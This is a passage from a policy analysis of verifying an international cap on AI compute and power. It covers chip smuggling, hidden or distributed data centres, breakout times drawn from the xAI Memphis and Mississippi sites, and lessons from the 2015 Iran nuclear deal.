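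Estimates of chip smuggling into China provide a partial check on the million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. It combines two calculations. One adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and corrects for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The results, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes in the first, for example, that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected.

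These chips probably overlap with the missing million, so the two figures shouldn't be added. Many also seem to be scattered. One Chinese seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which would need less than 1 MW.

One case from the same report shows how investigators could detect missing chips by comparing import records with a count at the sites, without having to find a hidden building. According to Bloomberg, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment with only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the other 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill a site of roughly 130 MW. Nobody has shown in court where they went, and Epoch AI treats them as uncertain.

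### Many small sites instead of one

A party could divide its chips among sites that are each too small to find. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each in place of one with 100,000. They think a state could afford the split even if it made a training run 30 percent more expensive.

However, each extra site adds another chance of discovery. If each of the 20 sites independently had a 10 percent chance of being found in a given year, the chance that all of them stayed hidden that year would be about 12 percent. The 10 percent figure is invented, and finding one site would not necessarily lead to the others.

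*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines a possible loophole in MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so someone might train a large model on clusters just below that limit, connected over the internet. Using a simulation to extrapolate from published experiments, the post's author found that the loophole was real. MIRI has since added a limit of 1,280 GB on a cluster's memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to the post, this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier run and requires five times as many clusters.

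The operation would then need tens of thousands of clusters and technicians to set up and maintain each one. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret, because somebody would talk, inspectors could visit suspicious places, and most chips would already be under supervision. The conclusion is plausible, but it comes from the organization that drafted the treaty, and nobody has tried training across that many clusters. The argument does not rely on power use, because no utility would notice clusters this small.

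Informants are probably the best hope for finding small sites. Wasil and colleagues describe a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people received a total of $83 million. A treaty body could offer similar sums, although a site with few employees has few people who could report it. Baker and colleagues also name data-center suppliers as a source of information, because a site needs many specialized parts besides its chips.

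### When the owner hides the site

All these limits on size assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if someone were, other parties could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide, but they say that the question is under-investigated and the uncertainty is large. Baker and colleagues also expect that a well-hidden site with strong operational security would be hard to find through inspections and images.

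This range includes most of what a treaty would be meant to prevent. In 90 days at 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 100,000 can perform 3 × 10²⁶, which is comparable to recent frontier training runs. "Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard, though, because even a 30 or 50 percent chance of being caught might deter a state from violating the treaty. Neither paper estimates that chance, and without an estimate we can't tell how strong the deterrent would be.

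The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. They may already have some that the public doesn't know about. But a government that relied on secret methods would find it hard to prove a violation to others without revealing those methods. According to an article in War on the Rocks, every additional measure of assurance may also expose valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves doubts that opponents of an agreement can use to demand more checks.

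### More computing below the detection limit

Koopmanschap and Barten give their detection limit as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the evidence for it is physical. Cooling towers and electricity bills depend on megawatts, whatever the chips can do with them. If the limit stays at 10 MW, the amount of computing that fits under it grows with every generation of chips. The table counts the power of the whole facility, including cooling:

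| Chips | Computing at a 10 MW site | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4,900 to 6,300 H100-equivalents | 160 to 200 MW |
| Rubin | 17,000 to 22,000 | 45 to 59 MW |
| five years after Rubin, at 34% a year | 73,000 to 95,000 | 11 to 14 MW |

A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would thus go from a conspicuous industrial plant to something barely above the detection limit. The middle row is already possible with chips now on sale, and ordinary upgrades, such as those Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site, are moving in the same direction.

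Better detection could offset some of this, but it would have to improve quickly. To keep finding sites with the same amount of computing, analysts would have to lower their detection limit by about a quarter every year, from 10 MW to 2.3 MW in five years. By then they would be looking for sites with two or three ordinary chillers on the roof. The 7 MW of Rubin chips that can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days already fit below the 10 MW limit.

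## How fast undeclared capacity could be added

Finding an undeclared site helps only if the other parties still have time to do something about it. That depends on breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control for the time a party would need, from the decision to break a limit, to obtain the capability that the limit is meant to deny. For AI power it has three parts:

breakout time = time to obtain power + time to install chips + time to run them to the forbidden result

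Warning time is the breakout time left when the other parties detect the violation. If a party needs 12 months to break out and the others find out after eight, they have four months to respond.

Adding up the time each stage takes overestimates the breakout time when stages overlap. A party can wait for power, put up a building and order chips at the same time, so only the slowest of these delays it. Technicians can't start the chips until the power and cooling work, but a training run can begin on the first racks while they install the rest. The wait for power usually determines the breakout time if the party already has its chips, but if it doesn't, the power may be ready long before the chips arrive.

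### Current lead times

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, uses 20 American projects in Epoch AI's data to estimate how long whole projects take. Sites that mainly used their own generators averaged 13 months from the start date to first operation, and sites that relied on the grid averaged 25. The report raises these figures to 18 and 30 months because the queues for grid connections have grown and Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects. It assumes that a 100 MW site takes another year to go from first operation to full power.

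These estimates count from the announcement or the start of construction, so they leave out earlier work on land and permits. A party starting from nothing would need longer. The dates are also uncertain, even for well-known sites. The report gives 13 months for the first phase of Stargate Abilene in one place and about 16 months in another.

Grid connections can take far longer than 30 months. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, connecting a project takes two to three years in Texas and typically five to seven elsewhere in the United States. Those figures are for power plants, however, and a data center's wait may be different.

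Equipment is also slow to arrive. Mondaq's *The Great Power Up* gives lead times of one to three years for large transformers and for reciprocating engines, which are large piston engines that drive generators, and two to four years for large gas turbines. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026) cites a wait of more than five years for turbines, from a workshop of manufacturers and researchers, and quotes an industry expert who puts smaller ones at 18 to 36 months. The smaller turbines matter more here because data centers mostly compete for turbines of 30 to 100 MW, according to POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*.

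Buildings and chips take less time. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. At xAI's first Memphis site, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network.

| Stage | Time | Source |
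|---|---|---|
| US site with its own power, to first operation | 18 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| US site on the grid, to first operation | 30 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| First operation to full power, 100 MW | 12 months, assumed | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Large transformer | 1 to 3 years | Mondaq |
| Large gas turbine | 2 to 4 years, or over 5 | Mondaq; The Vanguard USA |
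| Smaller gas turbine | 18 to 36 months | The Vanguard USA |
| Finished roof to first operation | 150 days, assumed | Epoch AI |
| First rack to start of training | 19 days, at one site | NVIDIA |

The equipment lead times apply to a new customer at the back of the queue, but a government can move its own project to the front. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets federal officials give some buyers priority for scarce parts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention this option but advise against using it much.

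Companies also have strong reasons to find a faster way. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data center $543 million over its life, and a three-month delay $178 million. The one-year loss is about 5.5 percent of the data center's value, and more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The model relies on many debatable assumptions, but its results explain why owners buy expensive on-site power. At $3,000 per kilowatt, the recent price that The Vanguard USA reports for gas turbines, 100 MW would cost $300 million before fuel. If the turbines brought the site online a year sooner, the owner would avoid a loss larger than their price.

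The same estimate gives a rough minimum for penalties. Gaining a year by breaking a cap would be worth about $45 million a month to a company with a 100 MW site, so the company would still profit after paying a smaller fine.

### The xAI site in Memphis

The best-documented case of capacity being added quickly is Colossus 1, the data center that xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. The company started with two big advantages, a building and chips. It took over a former Electrolux factory of about 70,000 square meters, so it didn't have to wait for construction. Fortune (2024) reports that xAI also took AI chips already delivered to Tesla, another company run by Elon Musk.

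A local chamber of commerce official told the television station WREG that, as of March 3, xAI wanted to be running by June 1. The chamber publicly announced the project on June 5. The city's utility planned to raise a nearby substation's capacity to 50 MW by August 1 for only $760,000, and xAI was to build a new 150 MW substation by 2025.

xAI's supercomputer site opened in July with 8 MW from the grid, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s xAI supercomputer gets 150MW power boost*. That was enough to run about 5,000 of the 100,000 H100s xAI was installing. Portable generators supplied the rest of the power.

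NVIDIA says that the two companies built the facility in 122 days. It gives no start or end date and had reason to make the project sound impressive, but the claim is plausible, since July began 120 days after March 3. It is less clear when all the chips could run together. TechRadar reports that the site lacked the power for this until the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies the region, approved a larger supply. But Epoch AI estimates that the site already had 139 MW of IT power in the summer of 2024, which would have been enough for all 100,000 chips.

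The grid connection took much longer than the building. TVA approved the 150 MW request in November 2024, when on-site gas turbines were already supplying part of the site's power, according to E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’*. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the temporary generators were still running while the utility worked on the first 150 MW and reviewed a request for another 150 MW. The new substation began supplying the site on May 1, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). xAI gained nine or ten months by generating its own power.

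Outsiders learned about the turbines in stages. Residents saw rows of them soon after the June announcement. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a detailed timeline, though the group has taken legal action against xAI. On August 1, 2024, the group asked the county health department for the permits and learned there were none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

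Then the group had the site photographed from the air. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* reported in April 2025 that the pictures showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 of them were running. Later that month, thermal images showed heat coming from more than 30.

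Outsiders knew within two months that the site had turbines, but they needed ten months to find out how many, even though nobody had hidden the site and anyone could have flown over it. A treaty organization that regularly photographed known sites would have counted the turbines sooner, but it would also have had to check every old factory where a company might do the same thing without announcing it.

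### A faster repeat in Mississippi

xAI put the power plant for its second data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. An affiliate bought the site of a former power station there on July 16, 2025. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, later filed a lawsuit alleging that turbines were installed between August 1 and December 18. It alleges there were at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). If that is right, xAI added more than 100 MW a month.

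Turbines ordered new in July 2025 could not have been running by December, so the mobile units on flatbed trailers that were running by then must have come from existing stock or earlier orders. One determined buyer can therefore get a few hundred megawatts faster than published lead times suggest. Those lead times are a better guide to how many buyers can do this, because the stock of spare mobile turbines is limited. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has begun making its own turbine blades to speed up its supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

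The first public sign of the Southaven turbines came in November 2025, when neighbors complained about the noise. Mississippi's environmental regulator had known since at least July that turbines were coming. If Mississippi had been a party to a power cap and had shared what its regulator knew, the other parties would have had four more months of warning.

### Different bottlenecks in the United States and China

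Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare how long projects take in ten countries. A typical project takes about 22 months to reach first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. They don't include China, so comparing it with the United States has to rely on less direct evidence.

China has more power available than the United States. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at about 5 percent of American generating capacity and 2.5 percent of China's. A 1 GW site would therefore need less than 0.2 percent of American capacity and less than 0.1 percent of Chinese capacity. China is also adding capacity faster, and its main grid companies belong to the state, which could presumably connect a favored site with little wait.

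Chips are harder to get in China. Epoch AI's central estimate of chip smuggling averages about 200,000 H100-equivalents a year between October 2022, when American export controls began, and the end of 2025. At that rate, smugglers would need about a year to supply the computing power of a 100 MW site full of Rubin chips (170,000 to 220,000 H100-equivalents), and about ten years for a 1 GW site. The wait would probably be shorter, since smuggling may have sped up and Chinese companies also have domestic chips and some legally bought ones. But even a two-year wait for chips would be longer than it took to get power for the Memphis site.

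In the United States, by contrast, electricity is a tighter constraint than chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that long delays could leave chips in warehouses for lack of electricity. Limits on power would therefore slow an American breakout more than a Chinese one, while limits on chip sales would slow a Chinese breakout more.

### Four ways to add computing

A party can add computing at a new site, in a converted factory or cryptocurrency mine, at a site it has already declared, or in a declared hall without increasing its power. The times in the table assume the party already has the chips.

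| Route | Time to first operation | Power | What others could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site | 18 to 30 months in the US | all new | land clearing, roofs, cooling plant, usually a substation |
| Converted factory or mine | 4 to 5 months | partly or wholly an existing connection | new cooling equipment and any new generators |
| Expansion at a declared site | about 3 months | more than declared | new equipment, higher meter readings |
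| Denser chips in a declared hall | a few weeks | unchanged | little from outside; a chip count would show it |

A new site gives the most warning. Free satellite images arrive roughly every three days, clouds permitting, and show the ground being cleared a year or more before the first chip runs. Even an analyst who notices only the finished roof has about five months of warning.

Converting an existing site skips most of these steps. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's site in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw its power through the substation of the Foxconn factory there. The four to five months in the table are based on the Memphis site and on Epoch AI's figure of 150 days for fitting out a finished building. Bitcoin mines also have large power connections, but many would take longer to convert because their light sheds lack the cooling and networks that AI chips need.

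Expansion can be just as quick. xAI took 92 days after opening Colossus 1 to double it, according to Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!*. The next phase at Colossus 2 should add more than 400 MW, as the company told investors, and at least 220,000 chips (Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026)). Under a treaty, inspectors would already know about such a site, and a sealed meter would record the extra load on its first day.

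Replacing H100s with Rubin chips is the fastest of the four routes. If the owner changed nothing else, the meter would record nothing unusual. The work could take as little as the 19 days in Memphis if the hall already had liquid cooling and the owner had the new racks waiting.

### Breakout times for 100 MW and 1 GW

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a party wants to complete one at a secret 100 MW site. With Rubin chips, 8-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, the run would take 66 days to reach the limit. A 1 GW site would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time.

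In the low case for 100 MW, the party matches the build time of the Memphis data center and has the whole site running after 122 days. Adding the 66-day training run brings the total to 188 days, or about six months.

In the high case, the party builds a new site and waits 30 months for grid power, then takes another year to bring the site to full power. If it waited for full power before starting the run, it would finish after 44 months. If it starts the run on the first racks and capacity grows evenly, it finishes about seven months into that year, or after 37 months in total.

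The low case for 1 GW is 12 months, the projected time for Colossus 2 to reach gigawatt scale according to Quartz (2026). The site seems to have taken somewhat longer. The local chamber announced it in March 2025, and 15 months later Epoch AI put it at 946 MW of IT power, or over a gigawatt with cooling. The high case is 3.6 years, the longest time in Epoch AI's data according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

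The last column shows the result if the party starts with no chips and takes 18 months, an invented figure, to receive them all.

| Site | Power and building | Breakout with chips in hand | Breakout if chips take 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, low | 4 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| 100 MW, high | 30 months, then a gradual ramp | 37 months | 37 months |
| 1 GW, low | 12 months | 14 months | 21 months |
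| 1 GW, high | 43 months | 45 months | 45 months |

Waiting for chips more than triples the time the fastest breakout takes. It doesn't lengthen the slow ones, because the chips still arrive before the power is available. In the low cases, the wait also makes 100 MW and 1 GW take equally long, although in practice ten times as many chips would take longer to collect.

If the party had only older H100 chips and used 16-bit numbers, the run at the 100 MW site would take 15 months instead of two. The computing would then be the slowest stage, since the power and chips could be ready in four months.

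A 1 GW project also reaches smaller capacities before it is finished. Colossus 2 had cooling for about 200 MW six months after the announcement. A party with Rubin chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run on that much power in about a month, so the other parties shouldn't assume they have 14 months just because the project is planned for 1 GW.

### Inspection intervals and warning time

In the worst case, a party starts work the day after a check, and the others find out at the next one. Subtracting the interval between checks from the breakout time gives the warning time that the parties can count on:

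| Violation, with chips in hand | Breakout | Monthly checks | Quarterly checks | Yearly checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin chips in a declared 100 MW hall | 85 days | 8 weeks | none | none |
| 100 MW, low | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months | none |
| 1 GW, low | 14 months | 13 months | 11 months | 2 months |
| 100 MW, high | 37 months | 36 months | 34 months | 25 months |
| 1 GW, high | 45 months | 44 months | 42 months | 33 months |

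The first row assumes 19 days to install the chips and 66 days for the run. Even quarterly visits would give no warning in that case, so declared sites would also need a continuous check on chips, such as cameras. Yearly checks are useful only against large or slow projects.

Monthly visits would also need far more inspectors than arms-control treaties have used. Visiting all 99 sites in Epoch AI's data every month would take nearly 1,200 inspections a year. New START allowed 18 a year, and at that rate visiting each site once would take five and a half years.

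For undeclared sites, "check" means a search of the whole country. The table is too optimistic because it assumes that each search finds every site, while small sites may escape several searches. Even in Memphis, where the site's location was well known, ten months passed before anyone outside the company could document the number of turbines, which is four months longer than the fastest 100 MW breakout.

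A party that has been caught may also keep adding capacity while the others argue about how to respond. Lawyers for the NAACP sent xAI formal notice about the Southaven turbines in February 2026 and sued in April. By the end of July, the company had 69 temporary turbines there. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case on October 30 but had not yet ruled on the request to shut the turbines down.

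This was a dispute about air pollution in an ordinary court, and a treaty could provide for a faster response. For example, the parties could agree in advance that a utility must disconnect an undeclared site within days. But a utility can't disconnect a site that makes its own power, so someone would have to stop the generators or the gas supply. In Southaven, the company and the state have agreed on a timetable for removing the temporary turbines. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026), the last will go in July 2027, 20 months after the neighbors first complained about the noise.

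## What uranium enrichment limits teach

Breakout time is best known from uranium enrichment, which governments have tried for decades to limit because it can produce material for nuclear weapons. Their most detailed attempt, the 2015 deal with Iran, specified how many centrifuges Iran could run, which model they had to be and what they could produce. Enrichment has also already faced the problem that threatens an AI power cap, because centrifuges did the same work as earlier machines with a small fraction of the electricity.

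### Why governments limit enrichment capacity

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Power plants generally need 4 to 5 percent, according to *Uranium Enrichment* by Centrus Energy, which sells reactor fuel. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* gives a figure of 85 percent or more for weapons-grade uranium. To raise the share, an enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and separates the slightly lighter molecules from the heavier ones. Each machine raises the share very little, so plants link many into a chain called a cascade.

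The separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of the work done to enrich uranium. SciPython points out that it is not a unit of energy, and two plants can use very different amounts of electricity to do the same number of SWU. A SWU is like a FLOP, and a plant's capacity in SWU per year is like a data center's speed in FLOP/s.

The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to weapons grade if the operator keeps running it through them. A government that builds a fuel plant therefore acquires much of what it needs for a bomb, and the plant's capacity determines how quickly it could make the weapons material. Official breakout estimates give the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, excluding the time to build the weapon itself.

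### How enrichment stopped showing up in the power supply

For decades, the United States made nearly all its enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which repeatedly pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. The pumping typically takes 2,400 to 2,500 kWh per SWU, but the American plants of the early 1970s needed just over 3,000 kWh. At full capacity, they drew about 6,000 MW, enough to power Minnesota at the time, and produced 17.2 million SWU a year.

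A country could not hide an electrical load of that size. In the late 1950s, CIA analysts estimated Soviet enrichment partly by working out how much electricity reached a plant in the Urals. One source was a Soviet magazine's photograph of a power-grid control room.

Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, need only about 50 to 60 kWh per SWU, 40 to 50 times less than diffusion. At Tricastin in France, a centrifuge plant with a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year replaced the diffusion plant, according to World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. At typical rates, the centrifuge plant needs 43 to 51 MW, while a diffusion plant with the same output would need more than 2 GW. The association puts world capacity in 2022 at 61.5 million SWU a year. Centrifuges could provide all of that with 350 to 420 MW, about a third of the IT power at Colossus 2.

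Electricity use then stopped being a useful clue. A centrifuge plant with a hundredth of the French plant's capacity would draw about half a megawatt, no more than a hospital. The public learned of Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002 from an Iranian opposition group, and of the one at Fordow in 2009 from the American, French and British leaders. Public accounts credit these discoveries to informants and intelligence services rather than to power records.

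If a treaty in the early 1970s had capped the electricity used for uranium enrichment at 6,000 MW, the amount the American plants needed, that much power would now allow about 15 times the world's present enrichment capacity, because of centrifuges. AI chips would take about 13 years to match the efficiency gain from centrifuges if computing per watt kept growing by 34 percent a year. The parties to an AI power cap would see this change coming and could lower the cap as chips improved.

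Iraq's experience suggests that a power limit works best against a country that can't get efficient machines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* describes an early method, electromagnetic separation, which the United States abandoned because it used so much electricity. Iraq adopted it anyway, partly because it could buy the magnet material without violating restrictions on technology transfer. A country cut off from the best AI chips similarly has to use less efficient ones, and the extra power they need also makes the country easier to find.

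### The limits in the 2015 Iran deal

Since electricity no longer revealed enrichment capacity, negotiators counted centrifuges. *Annex I* of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the limits. Iran concluded the plan with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The annex doesn't mention breakout time, but the Obama administration said the limits together would lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year, and keep it there for a decade.

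| Limit | Terms | Duration | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | at most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the old IR-1 model | 10 years | fixed both the number of machines and their efficiency |
| Enrichment level | at most 3.67% | 15 years | stopped Iran from using the permitted machines to get close to weapons grade |
| Stockpile | at most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level | 15 years | removed the head start that a large stock of partly enriched uranium gives |
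| Location | enrichment at Natanz only | 15 years | made enrichment anywhere else a violation in itself |
| Research | small tests of listed advanced models, without collecting enriched uranium | 10 years for most tests | kept better machines from being ready to install in bulk |
| Centrifuge parts | an inventory of all rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | made it harder to equip a secret plant |
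| Uranium ore concentrate | monitoring of everything Iran produced or bought | 25 years | made it harder to supply a secret plant |

The one-year estimate depended on several of these limits together. If only the number of centrifuges had been capped, Iran could have built up a stock of reactor-grade uranium over the years and then quickly enriched it to weapons grade. A cap on the stock alone would have let Iran install enough centrifuges to reach weapons grade quickly even from natural uranium.

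The annex also deals with practical problems that a limit on AI hardware would face. Iran had to store its surplus centrifuges under continuous monitoring. It could use them only to replace broken machines of the same model, one for one, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. A ban on chip upgrades could use this tested rule for replacing broken chips. The parties also committed to agree on a standard description of eight centrifuge models and a procedure for measuring the performance of three of them. Parties to an AI agreement would need something similar to weight a power cap by chip efficiency.

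Iran could do only limited research on advanced centrifuges. It could test the IR-5 only as a single machine and the IR-4 in cascades of up to ten. It had to recombine the enriched and depleted gas from its two most advanced test models, the IR-6 and IR-8, so that the tests produced no usable enriched uranium. It could develop new designs only as computer models unless a commission of the parties approved a prototype.

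Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran's limits on building centrifuges were due to loosen before the cap on how many it could run expired. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could build up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, but it could not fit them with rotors until the end of the tenth. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, objected that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the cap expired. Under a temporary power cap, an AI company could similarly stockpile new chips in the last two years, to switch on when the cap ended.

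The Iran nuclear deal allowed close monitoring. Inspectors could visit the Natanz enrichment site daily, and instruments there could measure the enrichment level continuously. Electronic seals transmitted their status, and Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors. The IAEA estimated that verifying the deal, including its extra inspection powers in Iran, would cost €10.4 million a year. That would buy the servers and network equipment for about half a megawatt of AI computing.

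If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access. The parties' commission then had seven days to advise, by a vote of five of its eight members if necessary, and Iran had three more days to comply. A 24-day delay is tolerable for uranium because inspectors take samples to look for traces, which are hard to remove. AI chips leave no such traces. xAI's first Memphis site went from its first rack to training in 19 days, and taking racks out should be no slower. But an owner would struggle to remove a substation and a large cooling plant in 24 days, so inspectors could still tell how much power the site had been built for.

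### From the American withdrawal to late 2026

In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. It enlarged its stockpile, raised the enrichment level and installed IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges. Each of these does several times the work of an IR-1, so the number of centrifuges became a much poorer measure of capacity than it had been in 2015.

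Iran stopped carrying out its remaining commitments on February 23, 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Since that month inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. According to the International Crisis Group, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told his board that Iran was undermining "continuity of knowledge" by refusing to let inspectors reach their own monitoring equipment. The term means an unbroken record of what exists and where it is. In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

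Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in on June 22. The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives its last estimate of Iran's stockpile, 9,875 kg of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began. The deal allowed 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, so Iran had nearly 50 times the limit. The stockpile included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent. By the agency's standard, that is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

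The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. In November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the 2025 strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been running. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA still can't verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or of another 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels.

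Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing started, and have never been inside. The IAEA doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Estimating breakout time requires knowing the size of the stockpile and the number of working centrifuges, and at the end of 2026 the IAEA can't verify either one.

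### Comparing enrichment limits with a power cap

| Point | Limits on enrichment | Power cap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machine count and efficiency | the deal fixed the number and the model | megawatts stay fixed while chips improve |
| Dual use | instruments can measure how enriched the product is | a meter reading doesn't show what the chips produce |
| Stockpile | inspectors can weigh it, and the owner can dilute it or ship it abroad | the owner can copy a trained model at almost no cost |
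| Number of sites | four declared enrichment plants in Iran | 99 in Epoch AI's data, and hundreds more above 10 MW |
| Ownership | mostly governments | mostly private companies and their tenants |
| Inspectorate | the IAEA, with decades of experience | none |

The two cases differ most in their stockpiles. Under the deal, Iran had to dilute any uranium above 300 kg or sell it abroad, and either step lengthened its breakout time again. Deleting an AI model achieves nothing if its owner has kept a copy, and even a trillion-parameter model fits on a single drive.

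AI also has a counterpart to partly enriched uranium, the partly trained model. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a developer legally completes 90 percent of that amount and saves the model. At a secret 100 MW site with Rubin chips, the remaining tenth would take about a week, compared with 66 days for the whole run. Negotiators limited this kind of head start in Iran by capping its stock of enriched uranium. A power cap can't limit the stock of partly trained models, because a saved model uses no electricity.

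The number of sites is less of an obstacle than it looks. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Monthly visits to all 99 sites in Epoch AI's data would amount to about 40 percent as many visits a year as the IAEA's field verifications. The work would need a new organization, for which the IAEA is a precedent.

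A bigger difference between enrichment and AI is private ownership. Four companies have almost all the world's enrichment capacity. Governments control three of them (Rosatom, CNNC and Orano), and the British and Dutch governments own two thirds of the fourth, Urenco. When one of these governments signs an enrichment limit, it is largely promising to restrain itself. A government that signed an AI power cap would have to impose it on companies with billions of dollars invested, competitors abroad and the money to go to court. But private companies find it harder than a state nuclear program does to keep a large site secret, because they have investors, suppliers and unhappy neighbors.

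### How the precedent supports a power cap

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows that a government will sometimes accept strict limits on a valuable civilian technology and let foreign inspectors check them every day. Iran removed centrifuges it had already paid for. At Fordow, the deal cut the number of centrifuges from about 2,700 to 1,044, by the Bipartisan Policy Center's count, and barred the remaining ones from enriching uranium. The limits held as long as both sides wanted them to, and inspectors could tell when Iran began to exceed them.

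The largest AI sites today also resemble diffusion plants more than centrifuge plants. They draw hundreds of megawatts, and nobody has yet found a way to run a million H100-equivalents on a few megawatts. Supporters of a power cap can argue that governments should use one while this is still true. A cap that worked for only five or ten years could still cover the years that matter most to supporters.

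Power capacity is also easier to verify after a gap in inspections than stocks of uranium or centrifuges, which inspectors can account for only with an unbroken record. After more than five years without access to Iran's centrifuge workshops, inspectors can't reconstruct how many centrifuges it made. A count of AI chips would have the same weakness. But if inspectors lost access to a data center for two years, they could return, read the plates on the transformers, test the meters and know its present capacity as well as they had before, though they would not know what the site had done in the meantime.

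Continuations claims more broadly that the nuclear verification system has held for over fifty years even though the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other. This is partly right, since most countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have never sought a bomb. But North Korea left the treaty and tested one, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The post also conflates two systems. IAEA safeguards mainly check countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while Washington and Moscow limited each other's missiles and warheads through separate treaties.

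### How it warns against one

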